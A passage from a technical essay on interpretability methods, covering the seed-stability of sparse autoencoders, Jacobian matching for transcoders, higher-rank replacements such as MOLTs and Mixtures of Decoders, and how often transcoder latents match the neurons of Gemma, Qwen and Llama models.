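Even these figures may overstate how much the SAEs learned in common. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had different starting weights, so they probably began from the same random directions. Suppose two latents each keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a common starting direction, and their remaining components are unrelated. Their similarity to each other will be $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, close to the threshold for a shared latent, although they have learned nothing in common. Paulo and Belrose found a similar problem with Gemma Scope. Google's researchers told them that every SAE in the collection had the same seed, so the good matches another team found between SAEs on adjacent layers may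 partly reflect identical starting weights.

### The same dictionary can give different codes

Two SAEs can agree on every decoder direction and still disagree about which latents are active. Take three directions in a plane,

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, 1), \qquad d_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1),$$

and the activation vector $(2, 1)$. It equals $2d_1 + d_2$ and also $d_1 + \sqrt2\,d_3$. Both codes are exact and have two active latents, so a TopK SAE has no reason to prefer either. An L1 penalty would favour the second, with a total activation of 2.41 instead of 3, which may be one reason why SAEs trained with that penalty are more stable.

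*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that this problem can occur for any encoder if the dictionary is unfavourable. The paper calls an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and almost the same codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. It proves that an SAE is nearly identifiable when reconstruction error is low, latents that fire together are nearly perpendicular, and the latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations. In the example above, $d_3$ is at 45 degrees to both other directions, so the second condition fails.

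They made three changes to the TopK SAE in turn. The first allows negative activations, so one latent can represent two opposite directions. The second penalises overlap between latents that are likely to fire together. The third replaces the single-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. They trained each version several times on synthetic data and on activations from Pythia 160M, with 40 active latents per input. In the table, "Dictionary" is the average cosine similarity of matched decoder directions, and "Code" is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one.

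| SAE | Synthetic: dictionary | Synthetic: code | Pythia: dictionary | Pythia: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The synthetic data have both positive and negative coefficients, which an ordinary TopK SAE represents poorly, so the improvement from the first change comes partly from the choice of data. With all three changes, the SAE became almost perfectly repeatable on synthetic data. On Pythia, the first change alone worked best, raising the overlap in codes from roughly 23 of the 40 active latents to 31. The version with all three changes had the lowest reconstruction error but was less stable than the ordinary SAE. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining difficulty on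 Pythia is optimisation, meaning that training stops at different solutions depending on where it starts.

### Stable artefacts

Nelson and colleagues treat stability as a prerequisite for finding a network's true features, not as proof of having found them. In absorption, for example, the absorbed code has a lower loss than the true one whatever the seed, so most runs should arrive at the same false latent. An SAE that is perfectly identifiable in Nelson and colleagues' sense could reproduce that latent every time.

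Repeating a training run can expose an artefact only if the new run changes what caused it. Changing the seed tests for accidents of initialisation. It would not expose a datapoint latent, because the same repeated input is still in the training data. A researcher would have to change the data instead. Likewise, a cross-layer transcoder that skips a step because of its sparsity penalty should skip it again with another seed. The false chat-only latents in L1 crosscoders recurred when a second group trained a crosscoder with the same kind of penalty.

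Agreement between dictionaries is therefore more convincing when they differ in width, sparsity, training data and type of loss. But requiring agreement across all these differences can be too strict, because a narrow dictionary may have one latent where a wide one legitimately has several.

### Rare features that one run misses

A latent that doesn't recur across SAEs could still be a model feature. Suppose a network has 200,000 features, and each SAE perfectly finds a random half of them. Any two SAEs would then share only about half of their latents, even though all of them are correct. Nelson and colleagues write that if two SAEs suggest two different mechanisms, they "surely cannot both be correct". That is true if the two accounts are complete and conflict, but SAEs can also differ because each finds only some of the features, in which case both can be correct.

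Real SAEs don't sample features this evenly. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the same MLP and found that about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. So the latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur, with some recurring almost every time and a large group hardly ever.

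That group could consist of noise, or of many real features that each have a small chance of getting a latent. Firing frequencies give some support to the second explanation. The latents that fired least often had no partners, and those that fired most often had partners in all eight other SAEs, but in between, many latents without partners fired more often than some of the stable ones. A rare feature contributes little to the average reconstruction error, so giving it a latent lowers that error only slightly, and whether it gets one may depend on the starting weights. SAEs also missed the rare features in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, where every feature was real.

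Unstable latents may also be different descriptions of the same thing, as when two SAEs divide the same curve at different points. Ghosh and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others, in which the latents that changed with the seed contributed little to reconstruction or prediction but clustered in low-dimensional subspaces that did recur. Such a result gives reason to believe that the subspaces reflect the network's activations, but not that any single direction within them does.

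## Comparing the derivatives of the approximation and the model

Small changes to the input expose a datapoint latent, while retraining the transcoder on the same data or measuring its test error does not. If the third coordinate of $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, \dots)$ rises by 0.1, Olah's absolute-value layer raises only its third output, but the datapoint latent raises the first three. Comparing derivatives checks every small change of this kind at once.

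### The Jacobian of a layer

The Jacobian of a layer at input $x$ is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial y_i / \partial x_j$, the rate at which output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes.

For an MLP with ReLU neurons, the table has a simple form. Let neuron $k$ have input weights $u_k$ and output weights $w_k$. If the neuron is off, a tiny nudge has no effect on it. If it is on, a nudge $\delta$ changes its activation by $u_k \cdot \delta$ and the output by $(u_k \cdot \delta)\,w_k$. A transcoder works in the same way, with encoder directions $e_i$ and decoder directions $d_i$, so

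$$J_{\text{MLP}}(x) = \sum_{k\ \text{active}} w_k u_k^\top, \qquad J_{\text{T}}(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i e_i^\top .$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix formed by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of another. The gated neurons in Gemma, Qwen and Llama also contribute one outer product each, but the direction they read changes with the input. Their nonlinearity is smooth, so almost every neuron contributes at least a little.

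Olah argues that the Jacobian describes a layer's mechanism less arbitrarily than its weights do. If a researcher multiplies a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and divides its output weights by 10, the neuron computes the same thing with different weights. Reordering the neurons also changes the weight matrices without changing what the layer computes. Neither change affects the outer products or their sum. The Jacobian also depends on which neurons are active together on real inputs, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

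A single Jacobian gives only the sum of the terms, and many sets of neurons have the same sum. Comparing Jacobians at different inputs helps to separate the terms. If neuron $k$ is the only one that switches off between two inputs, the two Jacobians differ by exactly $w_k u_k^\top$.

Derivatives also contain information that outputs on the training data do not. When the data lie on a curve, matching the outputs along the curve determines the response to small changes along it, but not to small changes away from it. The discussion of activation-space methods described a transcoder that learned segments of a curve when the MLP only rotated a plane. A rotation's output changes when the input moves in any direction in the plane. If only one latent is active on each segment, the transcoder's output doesn't respond to small changes in one of those directions, so comparing Jacobians would reveal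 the difference even though the outputs agree on the data.

### The datapoint latent at its own datapoint

At $p$, the first three coordinates are positive, so the absolute-value layer passes each of them through unchanged. The datapoint latent computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes the result to all three outputs. On these coordinates the Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{MLP}}(p) = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{T}}(p) = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

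The remaining coordinates are zero at $p$, where the usual convention gives ReLU a slope of zero, so they add nothing to either matrix.

There are two common ways to compare such matrices. The squared difference adds up the squares of all the entries of $J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{T}}$. Here the six off-diagonal entries are each wrong by 1, so it is 6. Jacobian alignment treats each matrix as one long vector and takes the cosine similarity:

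$$\frac{\langle J_{\text{MLP}}, J_{\text{T}}\rangle}{\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\rVert\,\lVert J_{\text{T}}\rVert} = \frac{3}{\sqrt3 \times 3} \approx 0.577 .$$

The outputs at $p$ agree exactly, yet the alignment is well below 1. Three correct latents, one per coordinate, would score 1.

Low alignment is a warning sign of memorisation only when the reconstruction error is also low. If the only active latent at $p$ were the correct one for $x_1$, the transcoder's Jacobian would have a single 1 in the top left corner, and its alignment would be $1/(\sqrt3 \times 1)$, also 0.577. But that transcoder would output $(1, 0, 0)$ and have a large reconstruction error, whereas the datapoint latent has none.

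### Measuring the difference with random nudges

Computing the full Jacobian of a language model takes a lot of computation and storage. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026), a paper from another area of machine learning, notes that extracting the full Jacobian generally takes one backward pass through the network for every row or column, and that storage grows with the square of the dimension. Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 dimensions, so its full Jacobian would require 2,560 passes and about 6.5 million stored numbers for every token.

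Olah avoids this by testing random directions. Let $D = J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{T}}$, and let $v$ be a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of $vv^\top$ is then the identity matrix, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Dv \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(D^\top D\, v v^\top\bigr) = \mathrm{tr}(D^\top D) = \lVert D \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where tr adds up the diagonal entries and $\lVert D \rVert_F^2$ is the squared difference. If $v$ has length one instead, the result has to be multiplied by the number of dimensions.

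At $p$, we can check this by hand with vectors whose entries are 1 or −1:

| Direction of nudge | Change in the layer's output | Change in the latent's output | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (3, 3, 3) | 12 |
| (1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) | (−1, −1, −1) | 4 |

Two of the eight possible sign patterns give 12 and the other six give 4, so the average is $(2 \times 12 + 6 \times 4)/8 = 6$, as it should be. A single draw can be far off, but training uses a new draw at each step, so the errors average out.

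Automatic differentiation gives $Jv$ without building $J$. A researcher could also run both models on $x$ and on $x + \epsilon v$ for a small $\epsilon$ and compare the changes in their outputs, which takes one extra pass through each.

This suggests a plainer way to think about the method. Let $q$ be the transcoder's ordinary error at $x$. If a nudge is too small to switch any unit on or off, the average squared error at $x + \epsilon v$ is

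$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert q + \epsilon D v \rVert^2 = \lVert q \rVert^2 + \epsilon^2 \lVert D \rVert_F^2 ,$$

because the cross term averages to zero. Comparing Jacobians therefore has the same effect as adding slightly altered copies of each input to the data and asking the real MLP for the correct outputs. This supplies the inputs near $p$ that Olah's toy data lacked.

### Jacobian matching as a training loss

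Olah's proposal, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference to the transcoder's training loss, with some weight $\mu$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty} + \mu\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}(x) - J_{\text{T}}(x) \rVert_F^2 .$$

A rough calculation shows how this changes the incentive to memorise. As before, memorising saves $2\lambda$ each time $p$ occurs, where $\lambda$ is the cost of one active latent. If the latent reads $s\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) - b$ and still outputs $p$ at $p$, its squared Jacobian difference there is

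$$3(1-s)^2 + 6s^2 = 3 - 6s + 9s^2 .$$

This is 6 for $s = 1$ and never less than 2, its value at $s = 1/3$. Memorising therefore adds at least $2\mu$ to the loss at $p$, and it can't reduce the overall loss if $\mu$ is larger than $\lambda$. The repetition rate doesn't affect this condition, because memorising $p$ raises and lowers the loss only when $p$ occurs. Without Jacobian matching, memorising increased the loss only on ordinary inputs, so enough repetition would always outweigh that increase.

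In Olah's experiment, adding the term greatly reduced his measure of memorisation. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the datapoint latent disappeared. The latents for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated, so each still had small weights on the other two. A researcher would identify the right coordinate for each latent but would also see these weights, which the layer doesn't have.

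*Jacobian matching* uses derivatives differently from *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2025), which trains dictionaries on a component's inputs and outputs so that the Jacobian connecting their latents is sparse. The latter aims for a computation with few connections, which isn't necessarily the one the network uses.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of Jacobian matching as a training loss for a language model's transcoders. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* says that the penalty "forces" a transcoder to learn a more similar computational procedure. That claim is too strong, since the method's published support comes from one toy layer, and especially since Olah himself describes a way around the penalty.

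### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a known problem in training image classifiers to resist adversarial attacks, in which a model learns to manipulate its gradients without becoming more robust. Olah describes a similar problem in transcoders, which can have latents with large weights, and therefore large derivatives, but biases so negative that the latents barely fire. These latents correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to a penalty on total activation.

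The calculation above missed this possibility because it assumed that only one latent was active at $p$. Suppose the transcoder keeps the datapoint latent and adds four more that barely fire:

| Latent | Activation at $p$ | Adds to the output | Adds to the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads $x_1+x_2+x_3-2$, writes $p$ | 1 | $p$ | $pp^\top$ |
| Reads $x_1+x_2+x_3-2.99$, writes $-p$ | 0.01 | $-0.01p$ | $-pp^\top$ |
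| Three that read $x_j - 0.99$ and write to output $j$ | 0.01 each | $0.01p$ | identity |
| All five | 1.04 | $p$ | identity |

Both the output and the Jacobian are now exactly right at $p$. The total activation is 1.04 (or about 1.8 if we weight each activation by the length of its decoder direction), compared with 3 for the three correct latents. But the transcoder has still memorised $p$. If the third coordinate falls to 0.9, the transcoder outputs $(0.91, 0.91, 0.9)$, while the layer outputs $(1, 1, 0.9)$.

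Penalising a strict count of active latents would remove the incentive, because the trick uses five latents and the correct code uses three. Olah reports that his tanh penalty, which approximates such a count, helps significantly. He also suggests penalising the size of each active latent's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the length of its encoder direction times the length of its decoder direction. In the example, these sizes add up to 9 for the five latents and 3 for the correct ones.

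The trick would probably be harder to learn on real data. It works here because $p$ recurs exactly, so a latent needs to be active only in a tiny region around it. If the activations vary between occurrences, the correcting latents have to stay active over a wider range and therefore fire more strongly. A researcher could also use larger nudges in training. A nudge of 0.1 is enough to expose the five latents.

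### The blur from superposition

Even a correct transcoder should not match the true Jacobian perfectly if the network uses superposition. Olah considers a feature that the MLP spreads over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other features. When the feature is active, all ten neurons are on, and the Jacobian includes their responses to everything else they read. He expects one large singular value for the feature and nine small ones for the rest. (The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it responds along a set of perpendicular input directions.)

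A small calculation bears this out. Let the feature have input direction $f$ and output direction $g$, and let neuron $k$ read $f + n_k$ and write $g + m_k$. The extra parts $n_k$ and $m_k$ belong to other features. If all these vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the Jacobian is

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{10} (g + m_k)(f + n_k)^\top ,$$

with one singular value of 11 and nine of 1. A transcoder latent that reads exactly $f$ and writes exactly $g$ has an alignment with $J$ of $10/\sqrt{130}$, or 0.877. The best possible single latent reaches 0.965, but only by mixing in some of the $n_k$ and $m_k$. A transcoder trained too hard on the Jacobian would therefore learn slightly wrong directions and score better for it.

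Olah concludes that training should push towards a better match, but that we shouldn't expect a perfect one. That seems right, but it makes the score hard to interpret, because an alignment of 0.8 could come from a correct transcoder of a network with a lot of superposition or from a partly unfaithful transcoder of a network with little. The small singular values can also matter, because when one of the other features is present along with the first, the network's response to it runs through the same neurons.

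### The cap that L0 sets

The number of active latents also limits the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian, which is the number of independent directions in which the output can respond to small changes in the input. Each active latent contributes an outer product of rank one, so if 50 latents are active, the Jacobian has a rank of at most 50. The MLP's Jacobian can have full rank because the MLP has thousands of neurons, most of them at least slightly active.

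If the true Jacobian has singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, the best alignment available to a transcoder with $K$ active latents is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}} .$$

For the absolute-value layer at $p$, all three singular values are 1, so a single latent's alignment can be at most $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.577$, which the datapoint latent already reaches. A transcoder can therefore score near the maximum and still be unfaithful, because the sparsity itself may be the problem.

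Shabalin and Piotrowski measured alignment and the cap in the 4B, 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3, using six published transcoders and 64 web-text sequences of 128 tokens. In layer 22 of the 4B model, the alignment was about 0.3 for a transcoder with roughly 47 active latents. If the MLP responded equally strongly in all 2,560 directions, the cap would be $\sqrt{47/2560}$, or about 0.14, so its response must be concentrated in far fewer directions.

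The rank limit explains only part of the gap between 0.3 and 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested a reduced MLP that kept, on each token, only as many of its most active neurons as the transcoder had active latents. Its derivative has the same rank limit, but in late layers its alignment was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders', which made up most of the difference between theirs and the maximum the rank limit allows. So derivatives much closer to the network's were possible at the same sparsity, but ordinary training didn't produce them. The transcoders' alignment came almost entirely from latents that resemble single neurons.

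Gemma 3 rescales each coordinate of the MLP's output. At many layers, fewer than ten neurons or latents line up with that rescaling, and they would dominate the cosine similarity if the Jacobians were compared after it. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore compared the Jacobians before the rescaling. They did not train any transcoder to match the Jacobian, so their results show how far ordinary transcoders are from the network, but they don't show whether Jacobian matching would bring them closer.

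### Replacements with a higher rank

Three other designs loosen the rank limit by adding linear maps, which can respond in many directions at once.

The simplest is the skip transcoder, which Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) introduced in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. It adds one linear map from the input straight to the output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b .$$

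The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ is the same on every input and can have full rank, so the latents only have to represent the part of the MLP's output that it misses. Paulo and colleagues found that this lowered the reconstruction error without affecting the latents' interpretability scores. If the MLP only rotates a plane, the skip connection can compute the rotation exactly and no latents are needed. But it is almost useless for the absolute-value layer, because each coordinate's slope is 1 on positive values and −1 on negative ones, and these average to zero.

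A sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT), the Anthropic alternative mentioned in connection with addition, chooses among many linear maps:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x .$$

The nonlinearity $\phi$ determines when transform $t$ is on and how strongly, and the matrix $U_t V_t$ acts on the input. Full matrices would take too many parameters, so Lindsey and colleagues limit the rank of each matrix. For every transform of rank 512, they use two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32, which worked better than giving them all the same rank.

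Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, take a different route to the same end with their Mixture of Decoders. It first computes a full set of hidden units $h$, as the original MLP does, and then lets a few of many "experts" decode them:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_n a_n W_n^\top h, \qquad W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n) .$$

Only $K$ of the coefficients $a_n$ are nonzero. All experts share the matrix $D$, and expert $n$ multiplies each output coordinate by its own factor from $c_n$. If none of those factors is zero, $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$, so every expert can have as high a rank as the original decoder. Sharing $D$ also makes the design practical. For the smallest GPT-2, 21,490 experts with separate matrices would need about 51 billion decoder parameters, while the shared version needs 19 million.

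| Replacement | What an active unit adds | Rank of the derivative with $K$ active units | What a list of firing conditions leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | A fixed vector, scaled | At most $K$ | One output vector per latent |
| Skip transcoder | The same, alongside one linear map that is always on | No limit from $K$ | The vectors and the linear map |
| MOLT | A linear map of the input, with rank 32 to 512 | At most the sum of the ranks plus $K$ | One matrix per transform |
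| Mixture of Decoders | A rescaled version of the full decoder | No limit from $K$ | Thousands of dense hidden units |

Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 sparse layers on four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every level of sparsity, their design preserved the models' predictions better than transcoders or skip transcoders did. Its reconstruction errors were up to ten times smaller. These results concern outputs, so they are better evidence that the design is accurate than that it follows the network's steps.

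### Larger transcoders align less well

Lindsey and colleagues measured how well the derivatives of transcoders and MOLTs aligned with those of the original MLP, averaged over many inputs, on the 18-layer model from Anthropic's circuit-tracing work. At the same L0, MOLTs had substantially higher alignment. Transcoders' alignment also appeared to get worse as the dictionaries grew, while MOLTs' alignment was more stable.

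The second finding matters more for anyone who relies on transcoders. Researchers usually make a dictionary larger to lower its error. If alignment falls at the same time, a larger transcoder predicts the MLP's output better but is less accurate about how that output responds to changes in the input. Lindsey and colleagues reasonably attribute the advantage of MOLTs to the rank limit, but that limit can't explain why alignment falls as transcoders grow, because at a fixed L0 it is the same for small and large dictionaries.

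The alignment more likely falls because larger dictionaries have narrower latents. A latent for sums of 6 and 9 can output the right digit without responding correctly when the representation of 6 moves slightly towards 7. Lindsey and colleagues complain that transcoders "shatter" a computation into very granular pieces, and if more shattering meant more latents of this kind, we would expect alignment to fall. They didn't test this explanation. They ran the comparison on one model and had not yet repeated it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they had measured the reconstruction errors.

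Comparing the two designs at equal L0 also favours MOLTs, because a single active transform of rank 512 can do far more than a single active latent, although the two designs had the same total number of parameters. Giving each unit more to do is an easy way to raise alignment. At the extreme, the original MLP has an alignment of exactly 1 with itself but is not interpretable.

A high alignment doesn't rule out memorisation in a MOLT either. Suppose a transform fires on $p$ with strength $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and copies the first three coordinates to the output. At $p$ its output is correct, but its derivative is the identity plus the matrix of ones, because a small change to the input changes both the vector it copies and how strongly it fires. The alignment is 0.816, much better than the datapoint latent's 0.577. This transform describes what the layer does to $p$ quite well,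 but it still gives $p$ a special unit that the layer lacks.

### The cost in interpretability

Interpretability scores for these designs mostly measure when a unit fires, and by that standard the extra rank does little harm. Lindsey and colleagues found that transforms responded to particular tokens in early layers and to more abstract contexts later, much as transcoder latents do. Higher-rank transforms fired more often but still made sense. For example, one responded to full stops and another to Spanish text. Oldfield and colleagues found their experts competitive with transcoder latents at detecting known concepts and steering generated text.

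Working out what a transform does when it fires is much harder. A transcoder latent always writes the same vector, so a researcher can check which tokens that vector promotes, but a transform's output depends on its input. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the activations before and after the layer and looked for pairs of latents that a transform connects strongly. They could make little sense of the pairs, presumably because overlapping directions produce many strong connections that never matter in practice. They had more success with attribution graphs for single prompts, in which they labelled each connection with the transforms that carried it. Some of the labels were informative, but many connections ran through transforms that fire on words such as "is". In one case, a "France" latent influenced a "Paris" latent through a "France" transform, so the label added no explanation.

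This approach also brings back the problems of SAEs. A MOLT does not represent the concepts that a transform connects, so the explanation depends on two other dictionaries, which have absorption and hedging.

In a Mixture of Decoders, the uninterpreted part is larger. Its sum can be rewritten as

$$\hat{y} = \Bigl(\sum_n a_n c_n\Bigr) * \bigl(D^\top h\bigr),$$

where $*$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The second factor is an ordinary dense MLP, and the sparse experts only rescale its output coordinates. A description of the experts says when each rescaling happens and leaves the dense part as opaque as the neurons the researcher started with. Oldfield and colleagues also found that their models naturally learn one shared expert that performs a common base transformation, and they compare it to the skip connection of a skip transcoder. Any computation that moves into such a component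 no longer needs latents, which may improve the scores of the ones that remain, but it also drops out of the explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that limiting the rank, as MOLTs do, encourages transforms with narrower and more readable roles than full-rank experts, but they say more work is needed to compare the two.

### Larger changes and skipped steps

All these comparisons apply only to very small changes. At $x_1 = 1$, the functions $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5)$ have the same value and slope, but at $x_1 = 0.2$ the first is 0.2 and the second is 0.5. Averaging over many inputs helps, because some will fall where the functions differ, but it gives no guarantee about inputs unlike those in the sample.

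The problem is worse for some common types of transcoder. In a JumpReLU transcoder, such as those for Gemma 3, a latent's activation jumps from zero to its threshold value when it switches on. The derivative describes the slope on either side but leaves out the jump. Likewise, a small change can make a TopK transcoder replace one active latent with another. Experiments that switch latents off or reverse their sign make much larger changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski list the restriction to first-order effects as a limitation of their study.

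For a cross-layer transcoder, it also matters which derivative the researcher takes. The hand-built version for the XOR network, which skips the second step, gives the same output as the network on every input between −1 and 1. Its derivatives with respect to the original inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ therefore match the network's wherever they are defined. Only the derivative of the second layer with respect to its own input differs. On $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, raising the intermediate value $e$ by 0.1 while keeping everything else the same raises the final value $i$ by 0.1 in the network but doesn't change it in the cross-layer transcoder.

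## Comparing latents with the model's own neurons

The Jacobians of an MLP and a transcoder are both sums over active units, so a researcher can compare individual terms as well as the totals. For each latent, the researcher looks for a neuron that reads from and writes to the same directions. A match is good evidence that the latent describes a step the network takes, because the neuron is part of the network.

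For several years, few researchers would have wanted their latents to match neurons. They trained dictionaries because neurons are polysemantic, and neurons also did worse in direct comparisons. For example, Ameisen and colleagues reported that transcoders beat neurons on both reconstruction and predictions at the same sparsity.

### The return to neurons

Some of this poor record came from how researchers ran the comparisons. Earlier work on circuits, the small sets of components that produce a particular behaviour, had treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as its neurons. But each coordinate mixes contributions from all the neurons, because each neuron adds a whole vector to the output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead used the activations just before the output weights, which give one number per neuron.

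They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". To test a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured $m(C)$, the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

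where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ means that every component has its average value. A circuit that reproduces the model's full preference scores 1. Switching from output coordinates to neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

SAE latents still gave slightly smaller circuits until the team changed how it selected neurons. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, estimates a neuron's importance by averaging gradients at several points between two inputs. The replacement, RelP, freezes the attention weights, the normalisation and part of each nonlinearity, so a single gradient can describe the neuron's effect. With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and the model's preference almost disappeared without them.

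The neurons in a small circuit aren't necessarily easy to interpret. The sentences follow templates, so a neuron that responds to many unrelated things in web text may have only one role in them. Arora and colleagues also repeated a case that Anthropic researchers had studied with a cross-layer transcoder, in which the model finds the capital of the state containing a given city. Small groups of neurons in Llama handled individual steps, such as mapping the city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

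Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran neurons through SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. These are their results for the middle layers of two models:

| Units tested | Gemma 2 2B: probing accuracy | Gemma 2 2B: absorption | Llama 3.1 8B: probing accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
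| SAE latents | 0.846 | 0.087 | 0.879 | 0.097 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.854 | 0.025 | – | – |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.000 | 0.876 | 0.000 |
| Ten most active neurons per token | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.832 | 0.000 |
| Neurons of a randomly initialised model | 0.798 | 0.007 | 0.837 | 0.002 |

The trained model's neurons score close to the dictionaries on probing and show no absorption. But the random model's neurons score nearly as well on probing and also show almost no absorption, so the similar scores of neurons and dictionaries are weak evidence that neurons and latents are equally good units.

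Ye and colleagues compared transcoder latents with the neurons of the same layer and found that most latents had no similar neuron. They suggest that the transcoder may be producing features that the model doesn't have. It could also have separated features that the network stores in superposition, as it is designed to do. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the latents that do match a neuron and then asked what the others contribute.

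### Two units for every neuron

Comparing directions is simple for a ReLU neuron, which reads one direction. In Gemma, Qwen and Llama, each neuron multiplies two values:

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}}\cdot x .$$

The function $\sigma$ is a smooth version of ReLU. When a neuron is strongly active, $g$ is usually positive and large enough that $\sigma(g) \approx g$. The activation is then roughly $g\,u$, and its gradient is

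$$\nabla_x a \approx u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}} .$$

If $g$ and $u$ are both 3, the activation is about 9 and the gradient points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$. Changing $u$ to −3 makes the activation about −9 and the gradient point along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$. It also reverses the vector the neuron writes, because the neuron multiplies its output weights by the activation.

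Shabalin and Piotrowski call these two directions the neuron's effective encoders. The directions are nearly perpendicular, so unrelated inputs can produce the neuron's positive and negative activations. The researchers therefore treat each neuron as two units, which gives 20,480 units for the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. The approximation holds best when $g$ and $u$ are about equally large. When $g$ is much larger, the neuron responds mostly to the $w_{\text{up}}$ direction.

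### What counts as a match

A neuron feature is a latent whose encoder and decoder both have a high cosine similarity with the same neuron, above 0.6 in some analyses and above 0.7 in others. In a space the size of Gemma 3 4B's, the closest of 20,480 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with a given latent, so these matches aren't due to chance. The cut-offs are still fairly loose, because at a cosine of 0.7 only about half of the latent's squared length lies along the neuron's direction.

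Two other findings make the category more convincing. In most of the transcoders, the latents that match on both sides form a separate cluster. They also tend to fire when their neuron is strongly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this with the AUC, the probability that the neuron is more active on a random token where the latent fires than on one where it doesn't. A close decoder match alone was not enough to give a high AUC. Among sampled latents whose decoders closely matched a neuron, the median AUC was 0.998 when the encoder matched closely too, but only about 0.61 when the encoder similarity was between 0.3 and 0.5.

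In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the median neuron feature covered only some of its neuron's strong activations. It fired about a third as often as the neuron ranked among the 32 most active neurons.

### How common neuron features are

The researchers examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the next table, the first two columns of figures use a cut-off of 0.6 at two-thirds of each model's depth. The last two use a stricter cut-off of 0.7 and average over each half of the model.

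| Model | Share of latents | Share of firings | Share of firings, early half | Share of firings, late half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 24% | 34% |

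(The rows for the Gemma models use the sparser of the published transcoders, and the Llama row uses the narrower one.)

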